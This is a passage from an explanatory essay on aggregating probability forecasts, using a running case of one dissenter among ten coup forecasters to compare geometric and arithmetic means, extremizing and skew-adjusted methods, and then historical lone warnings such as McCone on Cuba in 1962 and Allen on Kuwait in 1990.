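Even the corrected rule is very sensitive to the shared starting probability. Suppose the nine have independent evidence. If the starting probability was 2%, each of them has found some reassuring evidence, with a ratio of about 0.5, and multiplying gives a forecast of 0.08%. If it was 0.5%, each has found evidence pointing to a coup, and the forecast is 99.6%. If the nine all relied on one source, the analyst should count them as one forecaster, and the same two starting points give 17% and 46%. That range is still wide, so the rule is useful only when the analyst knows where the forecasters started and which of them has new evidence.

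### The case for averaging log odds

Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (2021), partly because of how it treats extreme forecasts. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and a well-informed insider gives it 0.1%. If the insider says 0.01% instead, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, going from 5.05% to 5.005%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from a 1.04% probability to 0.33%. The geometric mean therefore preserves much more of what the insider knows.

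Sevilla also values a property called *external Bayesianity*. If all the forecasters agree on how strong a new piece of evidence is, pooling their forecasts and then updating on the evidence should give the same result as updating first and then pooling. Suppose all ten hear of a mutiny and agree that it has a likelihood ratio of 5. The nine move from 1% to 4.8%, and the dissenter moves from 30% to 68%.

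| Rule | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Arithmetic mean | 16.9% | 11.1% |

The arithmetic mean's inconsistency comes from keeping everyone's weight fixed. Suppose a mutiny has a 50% chance of happening before a coup and a 10% chance in a quiet year. The dissenter's forecast then implied a 22% chance of a mutiny, and the nine's implied 10.4%. The mutiny is therefore evidence that the dissenter understands the country better, and Bayes' rule raises the dissenter's weight from 10% to 19%. With the new weights, updating the forecasts before averaging them gives 16.9%, the same as averaging first. External Bayesianity is thus a weak reason to prefer the geometric mean, unless the analyst has some reason not to reweight forecasters by how strongly they expected the news.

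Pettigrew and Weisberg explain in *Geometric Pooling* that taking the geometric mean of people's probabilities can discard evidence. Suppose you see 70 heads in 100 tosses of a coin, and a colleague sees 30 heads in 100 other tosses. You each hold a probability for every possible bias of the coin. Pooling those probabilities geometrically gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. The proportion of heads is right, but the result reflects only half the data, because together you saw 100 heads in 200 tosses.

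Multiplying would keep all the data, but it counts earlier data twice if the two of you pool more than once. Suppose you each toss once and pool, then toss again and pool again. You see a head and then a tail, while your colleague sees two tails. After the second pooling, the first tosses have been counted twice, giving two heads in six tosses instead of one in four.

With ten forecasters, the geometric mean keeps a tenth of each person's evidence, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. This is correct when all ten have the same evidence, because the tenths add up to one full copy. But when only the dissenter has any evidence, the analyst loses nine-tenths of it, so a likelihood ratio of 42 shrinks to 1.5.

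### The case for averaging probabilities

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021) argues that the arithmetic mean is the better quick rule. Its first argument is that the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, while the arithmetic mean gives each a third. A commenter suggests rescaling the three answers to add up to 100%. The post's author replies that the forecast for one event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

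A more important argument for the running case is that a very low probability doesn't always come from strong evidence. Suppose one expert thinks a coin is fair and gives a particular sequence of 20 tosses a chance of about one in a million. Another gives the same sequence 10%. Only the second expert claims to know something remarkable. The arithmetic mean of their forecasts is 5%, while the geometric mean is 0.03%. Similarly, a 1% forecast for a coup can rest on a base rate alone, whereas someone who says 30% must have a reason, good or bad.

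Averaging log odds also lets one overconfident person at the low end greatly reduce the combined forecast. Suppose one of the nine says "one in a billion" instead of 1%. The geometric mean drops from 1.4% to 0.3%, while the arithmetic mean only drops from 3.9% to 3.8%. If a coup would cost the analyst's employer $1 million and a $10,000 precaution would prevent the loss, the precaution is worth buying at 1.4% but not at 0.3%. If one forecaster says exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero, and no precaution would seem worth buying, however large the possible loss.

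The analyst can limit this damage by asking the forecaster about the strange number, or by treating every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, which brings the geometric mean back up to 1.2%. But replacing the extreme forecasts at both ends with the next most extreme ones would also replace the dissenter's 30% with 1%.

The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, since one absurdly high forecast can dominate it. A reader of the post imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a very good investment.

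Another reader applies the same ten numbers to the question of whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people estimate the chance from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The geometric mean is about one in 20 million in both cases, which is five times too high for the lottery and about two million times too low for the virus. A formula that uses only the ten numbers gives the same answer in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

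### When each average is right

The two means are answers to different questions. They are easiest to compare when the analyst trusts the 1% forecast and the 30% forecast equally, as she might if the nine forecasters had all copied one person whose record is as good as the dissenter's.

Suppose first that exactly one of the two is right and the analyst doesn't know which. In 200 situations like this, the true chance of a coup is 1% in half and 30% in the other half. There will be about 31 coups, so the right forecast is the arithmetic mean, 15.5%. Tammet and colleagues illustrate this with a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance for the other, and the two meanings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true.

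Suppose instead that both forecasters have read the same reports and each has slightly misjudged the odds those reports justify. If they are as likely to overestimate the odds by some factor as to underestimate them by the same factor, averaging the log odds tends to cancel the errors. The best estimate is then the geometric mean of the odds, which corresponds to a probability of about 6.2%.

This explanation is less convincing for all ten forecasts, since nine of them are identical. If the tenth is a one-off large mistake, the median handles it better than either mean.

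The arithmetic mean can also be right when people have studied separate samples. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that if two people observe large samples of equal size, averaging their forecasts for the next case gives nearly the same result as pooling the data. Suppose each of the ten forecasters counted coups in a different set of 100 comparable country-years. Nine found one coup each and the dissenter found 30. Together they found 39 in 1,000, or 3.9%. When results differ this much, the analyst should check whether the dissenter's countries were comparable.

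Each mean is also mathematically linked to one of the two scoring rules. Suppose the analyst would otherwise toss a coin to decide whether to report 1% or 30%. Reporting 15.5% improves on the coin toss's average Brier score by 0.021 whether or not a coup happens, and no other forecast guarantees as much. On the logarithmic score, 6.2% gives the largest guaranteed improvement, 0.12.

The geometric mean's guarantee applies under the logarithmic score, which is the better guide for coups, but a guarantee is most useful to someone who has no idea how likely each forecaster is to be right. If each has an even chance of being right, 15.5% has the better expected score under both rules.

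### What the tests can settle

Sevilla relies on theory and two large tests. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) reports one of these tests, which used forecasts from over 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean or the median, and an extremized version did better still.

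The other test, by Simon M, used about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The logarithmic score has its sign reversed, so lower is better on both scores.

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts count more | Logarithmic, equal weights | Logarithmic, recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.370 |
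| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.438 | 0.392 |

These results make the geometric mean a good default for ordinary questions, but part of its advantage may come from who was forecasting. Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance of the events they were asked about, so any rule that lowered their forecasts would have looked good. When every forecast is below 50%, the geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean. Sevilla also mentions experiments by Seaver in 1978 in which the two means did about equally well, and suspects that the forecasts were in a range where the two means are similar.

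AI forecasting systems provide newer evidence, but it may not carry over to people. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) prefers to combine repeated runs of the same system by averaging their log odds, for reasons it describes as empirical rather than formal. One reason is that a failed run counts as a forecast of 50%. If four runs say 95% and one fails, the arithmetic mean drops by nine percentage points, while the average of log odds drops by only about four. Similarly, if a spreadsheet recorded the tenth forecaster's blank answer as 50% in the running case, the arithmetic mean would be 5.9%, while averaging log odds would give 1.6%.

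This evidence doesn't settle how to treat a lone warning of a coup, because such tests contain few questions about rare events where one forecaster gave a high probability. Suppose that ten of the 850 Metaculus questions had looked like the running case, and that 3.9% was the correct probability for each. Using the geometric mean's 1.4% instead would have worsened the expected Brier score for the whole test by about 0.000007. The actual gap between the two means' Brier scores was 0.006 to 0.008, roughly a thousand times larger, so almost all of it must have come from other questions. A typical question in the test also had 78 forecasters, so one person would barely affect any average.

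Counting correct yes-or-no predictions would be even less informative, because Tammet and colleagues prove that for any two forecasts, the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and multiplication of the odds always fall on the same side of 50%. In the running case every rule gives "no coup", but an employer who would act at 3% needs to know whether the answer is 1.4% or 3.9%.

### Weighting forecasters by their record

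Both means can give some forecasters more weight than others. Sevilla concludes that the choice of weights usually matters much more than the choice of mean. On the Metaculus questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores more than changing the mean did. In the running case, both choices matter.

| Dissenter's share of the weight | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
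|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 6.2% | 15.5% |
| 75% | 14% | 23% |

If the analyst is averaging probabilities because one view must be right, the dissenter's weight should be the probability that the dissenter's view is right. The analyst can estimate this from past disagreements. Suppose the dissenter began with a weight of 10% and has disagreed with the nine on ten earlier questions, each time forecasting 30% when they forecast 1%. If none of the events happened, Bayes' rule reduces the weight to 0.3%, and the new forecast is 1.1%. If one happened, the weight rises to 13% and the forecast is 4.7%. If two happened, the weight rises to 86% and the forecast is 26%.

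One more coup can therefore change the answer more than fivefold. The method also assumes that either 1% or 30% is right, so it's best to correct the dissenter's forecast for past overconfidence before weighting it.

Roger Cooke's *classical model*, published in 1991, is the best-known formal system of this kind. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers already know. For each quantity, they give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. They earn weight if their ranges are narrow and do contain the true values about that often. Anyone whose calibration is too poor gets no weight. The organisers then take a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' answers to the real question.

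This method rewards demonstrated skill, but with ten forecasters the result can depend heavily on who passes the test. The forecast is 15.5% if only the dissenter and one of the nine pass, with equal scores, but 1% if the dissenter fails. Good test questions for coups are also hard to find, because an expert who can estimate an army's size or pay may still be poor at judging when its officers will revolt.

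Researchers can also learn the weights from past forecasts. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) does this for groups of AI models, using weighted averages of both probabilities and log odds. Researchers can test AI models on thousands of old questions, but a human dissenter may have made only a handful of relevant forecasts. With that little data, equal or nearly equal weights are safer than the weights that would have worked best in the past.

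### Choosing a rule

The analyst should choose the rule that matches the most plausible explanation of the disagreement, before seeing which answer each rule gives.

| Explanation | What to do | Forecast in the running case |
|---|---|---|
| The dissenter has real evidence that the nine lack | Multiply the starting odds by the warning's likelihood ratio | 30% if the ratio is 42, 6% if it is 6.5 |
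| There are rival views and only one is right | Average the probabilities, weighting each view by its chance of being right | 3.9% if the dissenter's view has a 10% chance |
| All ten made ordinary errors in judging the same evidence | Average the log odds | 1.4% |
| The 30% is probably a slip, and nobody can check | Take the median | 1% |

Often several explanations remain possible, but only one can be the main reason for the disagreement. The analyst can therefore average the forecasts they lead to, weighted by how likely each explanation is. Suppose the analyst gives a 10% chance to real evidence with a ratio of 42, 30% to rival views, 40% to ordinary errors and 20% to a slip. The combined forecast is 4.9%. Three of those 4.9 percentage points come from the 10% chance that the dissenter has real evidence, so another hour checking that evidence is more useful than an hour comparing averages.

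## Extremizing, and methods that give a minority more weight

The median and both means always fall between the lowest and highest forecasts, but the right answer can lie outside that range. If ten people each have a different reason to think a coup is slightly more likely than usual, someone who knew all ten reasons would be more worried than any of them. *Extremizing* is meant to correct for this by moving the pooled forecast further from a reference point, usually 50%. It often makes forecasts of ordinary events more accurate, but in the running case the usual version leaves the dissenter's warning with almost no effect.

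### Why pooled forecasts are often too timid

Neyman uses a coin to explain the problem. The coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Two experts forecast tomorrow's toss, and both start at 50%. Each then sees a practice toss land heads and moves to 67%. The pooled forecast should be 67% if they watched the same toss, but 75% if they watched different tosses, because together they have then seen two heads. Averaging their forecasts gives 67% in both cases.

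*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) describes a version in which the right answer is even higher. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and two forecasters estimate the chance that a coin drawn at random is the two-headed one. Seeing one head again moves each of them from 50% to 67%, but two separate heads justify 80%, because each head has a likelihood ratio of 2 and the ratios multiply to 4. In Neyman's version the second head adds less, because both tosses are only evidence about the coin's unknown bias. When both forecasters say 67%, the right answer can therefore be 67%, 75% or 80%, and the analyst can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

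The three researchers model partly shared evidence by imagining all the relevant information as a pool of tiny particles, some positive and some negative. The event happens if the positive particles outweigh the negative ones, and each forecaster sees the total of only some of the particles. Suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the pool and both say 60%. The best combined forecast is 60% if they saw the same particles, 64% if half of what each saw was shared, and 75% if none was.

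In this model, the right push grows with the number of forecasters, their expertise and their diversity. It shrinks when they work together, use the same sources or face a harder problem. If each forecaster holds only a tiny part of the pool of information, the typical push is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × overlap), which is also the formula given earlier for the effective number of independent forecasters. On a scale close to log odds, the push is about 1.2 for ten people who share 80% of their information and about 5.3 for ten who share 10%.

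Teams that share information well should therefore need little extremizing. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding by Tetlock and Gardner that extremizing doesn't help teams of superforecasters much. If the ten forecasters in the running case had spent a week exchanging reports before they answered, the analyst would have little reason to extremize their average.

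Jonathan Baron and colleagues give a similar explanation in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). Individual forecasters are cautious because of what they don't know, and pooling their forecasts doesn't remove that caution, even though the group knows more than any one member.

Their other reason is that random errors near the ends of the scale pull the arithmetic mean toward the middle. Suppose three forecasters should all say 1%, but one overestimates the odds by a factor of five and another underestimates them by as much. They say 4.8%, 1% and 0.2%, and the arithmetic mean is 2%, twice what it should be. The median and the mean of the log odds both still give 1%. In the running case, this is a reason to suspect the arithmetic mean of 3.9% is too high, but only if the dissenter's 30% is a random error.

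### How far to push

Extremizing a pool of log odds takes one line of arithmetic:

new log odds = reference log odds + d × (average log odds − reference log odds)

A factor d of 1 leaves the average unchanged, a larger factor moves it away from the reference point, and a smaller one moves it closer. Researchers usually choose the d that would have worked best on past questions. Neyman reports that doubling the average log odds did well on real forecasts.

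Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, derive a factor from theory instead. They consider estimates of a quantity, such as next year's economic growth, when everyone knows the historical average. If n experts each hold a separate, independent part of the answer, the ideal factor can be as high as n, but if they all have the same information it is 1. The analyst doesn't know which situation applies, so Neyman and Roughgarden look for the factor with the best guarantee in the worst case:

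d = n × (√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) ÷ (n² − n − 1)

The factor is 1.29 for two experts and 1.62 for ten, and it never exceeds about 1.73. Suppose growth has averaged 3% and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. Their mean is 1.3%. Multiplying its distance from 3% by 1.42, the factor for three experts, lowers the forecast to 0.6%.

Someone with all the experts' information could improve on the historical average by some amount. With ten experts, the method guarantees at least 23% of that improvement, while plain averaging guarantees 18%. Both guarantees require each new piece of information to be worth less the more the analyst already has. That condition can fail for a coup. One forecaster may know that the presidential guard has left the capital, and another that a general has cancelled a trip abroad. If neither fact is alarming without the other, both forecasters will say 1%, and no one can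 calculate the true risk from their forecasts alone.

Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, applied this factor to log odds and tested it on 899 resolved Metaculus questions. With more weight on recent forecasts, the plain mean of log odds had a Brier score of 0.116. Extremizing away from 50% improved it to 0.111, and extremizing away from 36%, the proportion of events that happened, improved it to 0.106. Sevilla could calculate this proportion only after the questions had closed, but it seems to have been fairly stable over time.

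Neyman warned Sevilla that the proof covers averages of ordinary quantities, not log odds, and that the extremizing factor should ultimately come from data. Neyman also suspects that forecasts should be extremized less when they are close together, because close agreement suggests shared information.

### Extremizing a forecast of a rare event

In the running case, the reference point matters far more than it did on Metaculus. The geometric mean of the ten forecasters' odds gives a probability of 1.4%. Extremizing lowers that forecast if the analyst uses 50% as the reference point, but raises it if the analyst uses the base rate of 1%.

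| Factor | Pushing away from 50% | Pushing away from a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no push) | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 1.62 | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 2.1% |
| 5 | Less than one in a billion | 6.2% |
| 10 | About one in two quintillion | 30% |

Extremizing away from 50% with the factor for ten forecasters gives 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% that the nine forecast. The calculation treats each 1% forecast as if the forecaster had started at 50% and then found strong evidence against a coup. But the nine may have found no evidence and just repeated the base rate.

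Pushing away from the base rate gives 1.8%, 17 times as much. A factor of 10 restores all the evidence that averaging loses, so it gives 30%, the same as multiplying the evidence. It is right under the same conditions.

Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that "extreme" should always mean far from the base rate. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. Averages of forecasts are too close to the base rate because every forecaster's probability is already shifted towards it.

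The analyst has to use the base rate the forecasters started from, not a preferred one. With a factor of 1.62, the same ten forecasts give 7.3% if everyone started from 0.1%, and 0.6% if everyone started from 6%. As with multiplying the evidence, a lower starting point gives a higher forecast, because the nine must then have found evidence that the event was more likely.

A commenter on Sevilla's post suggests two substitutes for the forecasters' starting point when it is unknown. One is the group's earlier forecast on the same question. The other is the average forecast of well-calibrated people who know little about the subject and haven't researched it. Either would probably be a better reference point for a coup than 50%.

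### When the push should be inward

Shared information can make even a plain average too extreme. In an example by Lichtendahl and colleagues, two experts forecast whether a loan will default, when the default rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Each examines two past loans. The first finds two defaults and says 75%, while the second finds one and says 50%, so their average is 62.5%.

If the experts examined four different loans, they found three defaults, and the right forecast is 67%, which is further from the starting point of 50% than the average is. If instead one loan was in both samples, it must have defaulted, because the first expert saw only defaults, and the average counts it twice. Together the experts have then seen two defaults in three loans, and the right forecast is 60%.

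The later version of the paper, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, fits such a method to several public datasets. The method pulled the average inward in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset. Inward pulls were much more common when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it. The ten forecasters would be split this way if the base rate were 2%. Extremizing with a factor of 1.62 would then push the pooled 1.4% down to 1.2%, whereas an inward pull would move it up towards 2%.

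The practical gain may be small. In the 2019 tests, which combined three statistical models' forecasts for about a million home loans, the method had an average logarithmic score of 0.2327 (lower is better), compared with 0.2329 for a fitted pool of log odds with no base-rate term. Loan defaults were also not very rare, at 8.5%, and the researchers had enough past cases to estimate every weight.

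### Surprisingly popular answers

Extremizing treats all forecasters alike. In 2017 Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find a minority that knows more than the majority. They ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose we ask 100 people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known. Sixty people say yes and predict that 90% of the group will agree with them. The other 40 say no, but many of them know that the mistake is common, so they predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is 82% for yes and 18% for no. Since 40% actually say no, more than predicted, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

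The method works here because the people who know the truth can also predict the majority's error, while the majority doesn't suspect it is missing anything. The method can also filter out a minority that is merely stubborn. If everyone expects 5% of the group to believe a famous conspiracy theory, and 5% do, the theory isn't surprisingly popular.

In *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, Powell (a mathematician, not the political scientist who lists coups), Satopää and colleagues report that this method and two later ones of the same kind succeeded on general-knowledge questions. That is limited evidence about coups, because nobody knows for certain whether a government will fall next year, as some people know the capital of Pennsylvania.

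Prelec had already used the idea in 2004 to reward people for answering honestly when nobody can check their answers, at least not for a long time. According to Neyman, the scheme rewards people for accurately predicting others' answers and for giving surprisingly popular answers. If everyone else answers honestly, each person does best by answering honestly too. The scheme could be useful for forecasts about the distant future, when waiting for the outcome isn't practical.

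With ten forecasters, the method is too crude to settle the running case. Suppose the analyst asks whether the chance of a coup is above 10%, and only the dissenter says yes. That is 10% of the group, so the method picks the dissenter's answer as "surprisingly popular" if the group predicted on average that 9% would say yes, but not if it predicted 11%. The method would also pick a yes typed by mistake if nobody had expected a yes.

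### The skew-adjusted mean

Powell and colleagues try to find informed minorities without asking a second question. They use the *skewness* of the forecasts, which measures how lopsided they are. Skewness is the average of the cubed differences between each forecast and the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation.

Cubing the distances from the mean gives a few distant forecasts great influence on the skewness. In the running case, the nine are each 2.9 percentage points below the mean of 3.9%, and the dissenter is 26.1 points above it. These distances sum to zero, but when cubed, the nine contribute about −220 in total and the dissenter about +17,800. A small group therefore makes the skewness positive if it is far above the majority and negative if it is far below.

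Forecasts near 0% are lopsided anyway, because they have more room to spread upward than downward. Powell and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the skewness of a standard bell-like or J-shaped curve, the beta distribution, with the same mean and variance. What remains is the *excess skewness*, and the full formula is

log odds of the event = a + b × (log odds of the mean forecast) + c × ∛(excess skewness)

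The number b sets how strongly to extremize, and a helps set the reference point. The cube root undoes the cubing, so that very distant forecasts don't dominate. A positive c moves the forecast towards the minority, and a negative c moves it away. The value of c comes from a regression on past questions with known outcomes, not from judgement, so it is positive only if minorities in that group have tended to be right.

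The researchers tested the method on 462 questions from the Good Judgment Project, with about 500 forecasters per question. They fitted the three numbers on nine-tenths of the questions, scored the forecasts on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had scored every question. They used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.098 |
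| Trimmed mean | 0.084 |
| Mean of log odds | 0.063 |
| Extremized mean | 0.061 |
| Mean of the five forecasters with the best past scores | 0.054 |
| Skew-adjusted extremized mean | 0.046 |

The value of c was positive, so minorities in this group tended to be well informed. The adjusted forecast was on the right side of 50% for 95% of the questions, compared with 91% for the ordinary extremized mean. Allowing for minorities also raised b from 3.4 to 4.8, so the formula could give the majority more weight when no minority disagreed. The adjusted forecast was closer to what happened on most of the 20 questions where the two methods differed most. Five of those questions were about whether a president or prime minister would leave office, including one about Ukraine's Viktor Yanukovych in 2014.

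On 500 general-knowledge statements, c was again positive, but the score improved less, from 0.107 to 0.098. Powell and colleagues suspect that useful information is often "lumpy", meaning that a few people know a decisive fact that the rest don't. They also admit that skewness might predict outcomes for some other reason.

These results are good evidence for listening to minorities in large groups, but they don't show that a lone dissenter is usually right. In a group of 500, even a 2% minority is ten forecasters, and a single typing error would hardly affect the skewness. About 20% of the geopolitical events happened, so most were far less rare than a coup. Averaging the five forecasters with the best past scores, without any skewness formula, achieved 85% of the adjusted method's improvement over the arithmetic mean.

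### One dissenter among ten

In the running case, the skew-adjusted mean would move the forecast away from the dissenter's. The ten forecasts have a skewness of 2.7, but a beta distribution with the same mean and variance has a skewness of 3.6. The excess is therefore −0.9, and the formula treats the dissenter as a minority on the low side. With the rough values that suited both datasets (a = −1, b = 4 and c = 2), the adjustment for skewness lowers the forecast from about one in a million to one in seven million.

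The adjustment is also erratic in a group this small. When nine people agree exactly and the tenth gives a higher forecast, the skewness is 2.7 however much higher that forecast is, and only the beta distribution's skewness changes. A dissenting forecast of 3% gives an excess of +1.7, which raises the group forecast. A dissenting forecast of 30% lowers it, and one of 90% barely changes it. Powell and colleagues advise using the method only with at least 30 forecasts per event and at least 30 past events from which to estimate a, b and c.

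Their basic idea of deciding from past cases can still help. The analyst can look up every question on which exactly one of the ten gave a forecast near 30% while the others stayed near 1%, no matter who the dissenter was. This should produce more cases than one person's record. If there were 20 such questions and the event happened in three, the rate would be 15%. Because 20 cases are few, the analyst might add ten imaginary ones with an event rate of 3.9%, the arithmetic mean of the ten forecasts, which gives a forecast of about 11%. If none of the 20 events had happened, the same calculation would give 1.3%. Some of the 20 cases may be the present dissenter's own, so the analyst shouldn't also apply that person's likelihood ratio to the result.

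Asking people to predict one another's answers can uncover a private fact as well as a misread question. Before showing anyone the results, the analyst can ask the dissenter what the other nine will say and why. Suppose the dissenter answers, "They'll all say 1%, because they don't know that the guard hasn't been paid since March." The dissenter has predicted the others' answers correctly and given a fact that the analyst can check. A dissenter who expected most of the others to say 30% may have misjudged how widely known their evidence is. But predicting the disagreement correctly is not enough by itself, because people with a fixed and mistaken idea also know that most others reject it.

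## Lone warnings that proved right, and the false alarms beside them

Much of what people believe about lone dissenters comes from famous cases in which one was right. Three well-documented cases are the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and martial law in South Korea in 2024. In each, a well-placed person warned of the event, most others thought it unlikely, and it happened. To learn from these cases, an analyst has to ignore the outcome and work out how far each warning should have moved a forecast when it was given. Nobody wrote down likelihood ratios at the time, so the ones below are rough guesses.

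### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began shipping large quantities of arms to Cuba. On 19 September the American intelligence agencies approved a joint estimate, drafted by Sherman Kent's Board of National Estimates, that the Soviets were unlikely to put nuclear missiles on the island. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had been arguing the opposite since August. On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites.

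The board had no direct evidence of Soviet plans, so it reasoned from past behaviour. Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, explains that Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and surely knew how Americans would react to a nuclear base in Cuba. The arms already arriving seemed intended to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack, and a missile base might provoke such an attack.

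McCone had no secret source either. *Mind-Sets and Missiles* (Absher, 2009), an account by one of Kent's junior analysts, describes his argument. The Soviets were installing anti-aircraft missiles that weren't protecting any airfields, so McCone concluded that they were there to stop American planes from seeing nuclear missiles. He warned President Kennedy four times between 10 and 23 August. On 7 September he cabled from his honeymoon in France to urge more reconnaissance flights. Three days later he called it "quite possible" that the defences were meant to hide medium-range missiles that had yet to arrive.

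Before the estimate went out, Kent told his staff that McCone expected missiles but knew nothing they didn't. He then asked each of them for an opinion, and Absher recalls that nobody agreed with McCone. Those opinions were far from independent, because everyone had the same reports, heard Kent's summary first and answered in front of colleagues. McCone was not alone in expecting missiles, since a CIA document collection (1992) lists Kenneth Keating of New York as a "Senator who warned of missiles in Cuba".

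Kent defended the estimate by arguing that the evidence didn't support any other. Observers had sent more than a thousand reports from Cuba in the six months before 14 October. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight that might have concerned nuclear missiles or other offensive weapons, and Kent thought that no more than three of them should have given anyone pause. None of those three had arrived by 19 September. Even in early October, Kent argued, they would only have justified softening the words "highly unlikely". He also rejected always presenting the worst case, because readers would tire of it and ignore it when the danger was real. His board had already raised one false alarm, when it called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility" and no attack came.

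Much of this is fair, and the arrival of the missiles doesn't by itself prove the estimate was unreasonable. Kent's board had also predicted the American reaction correctly. Two of Nikita Khrushchev's own advisers had too, but he went ahead anyway. According to Absher, Anastas Mikoyan doubted that the Americans would accept the missiles, and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, predicted a "political explosion" in the United States.

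Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, criticises the board for an assumption that nobody seems to have tested. The analysts assumed that Moscow understood how strongly Americans felt about Castro and that a Soviet leader would weigh risks much as a Western one would. Khrushchev apparently calculated that the United States wouldn't dare to act once the missiles were operational. Smith thinks the board should have stated its assumption openly, which is good advice, but concedes that this might not have changed anyone's mind about Khrushchev. We also can't tell from a study of one failure how many false alarms the same advice would produce elsewhere.

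Kent's staff made a more serious mistake in assuming that planes had looked for missile sites and found none. Kent wrote that aerial photography in September had failed to find any and had repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong, and Smith repeats this without objection. But Absher points out that no U-2 successfully flew over or near Cuba between 5 and 26 September, and that none crossed the interior for 39 days before the flight of 14 October.

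As a rough calculation, suppose "highly unlikely" meant 5%. If the Soviets were planning to bring nuclear missiles, there was perhaps a 90% chance that they would install anti-aircraft missiles first, compared with perhaps 30% if they only wanted to protect Castro. McCone's evidence then had a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the forecast to 14%. Now suppose that a U-2 flight would have spotted missile sites four times out of five. An analyst who wrongly believed that a flight had found nothing would multiply the odds by 0.2 and end up at 3%, below the original 5%.

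A 14% chance of nuclear missiles 90 miles from Florida was reason enough to go and look. But Taiwan had lost a U-2 over China on 8 September, and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, feared the same over Cuba. As a compromise, the planes flew at least 25 miles from the coast, and their photographs showed more anti-aircraft sites but no nuclear missiles. When McCone returned and saw a map of how little the planes had covered, he told a meeting on 3 October that he couldn't say there were no offensive missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy then approved flights over the interior, starting with an area near San Cristobal where an agent had reported secret work under Soviet guard.

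Smith quotes a scholarly study's claim that McCone's dissent "holds no interesting general lesson for intelligence assessment". That may be true of the dissent as a forecast, because McCone had run the CIA for less than a year and nobody could say how often he raised such alarms. But he also did something any dissenter can do, which was to ask for the one piece of evidence that could settle the question.

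### Kuwait, 1990

On 17 July 1990 Saddam Hussein threatened action against Arab states that were keeping oil cheap, and Iraqi troops began to gather near Kuwait. On 2 August they invaded and took the whole country. Charles Allen, the US national intelligence officer for warning, had concluded a week earlier that they would. In an interview for *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel, 1997), Allen said his evidence was mainly images showing far more troops than Iraq needed to seize Kuwait's share of a disputed oilfield.

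SourceWatch's *Charles E. Allen*, a wiki page, quotes the political scientist Richard Russell on a memorandum of 25 July in which Allen put the chance of some sort of military operation at better than 60%. That estimate also covered operations smaller than the full invasion that followed. The former CIA analyst Patrick Eddington writes that Allen's office warned the White House that Saddam might take northern Kuwait, where the oilfields were. If half of the 60% was for an operation that stopped there, Allen's figure implies only about a 30% chance of a full invasion.

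Few senior officials believed even that. Davis recounts that for a year analysts had been predicting that Iraq wouldn't start a war soon. They assumed it needed several years to recover from its war with Iran, and they rarely examined that assumption. According to Mitzel, many people also thought that one Arab state would never attack another, although in 1961 Britain had sent troops to Kuwait to prevent an Iraqi invasion.

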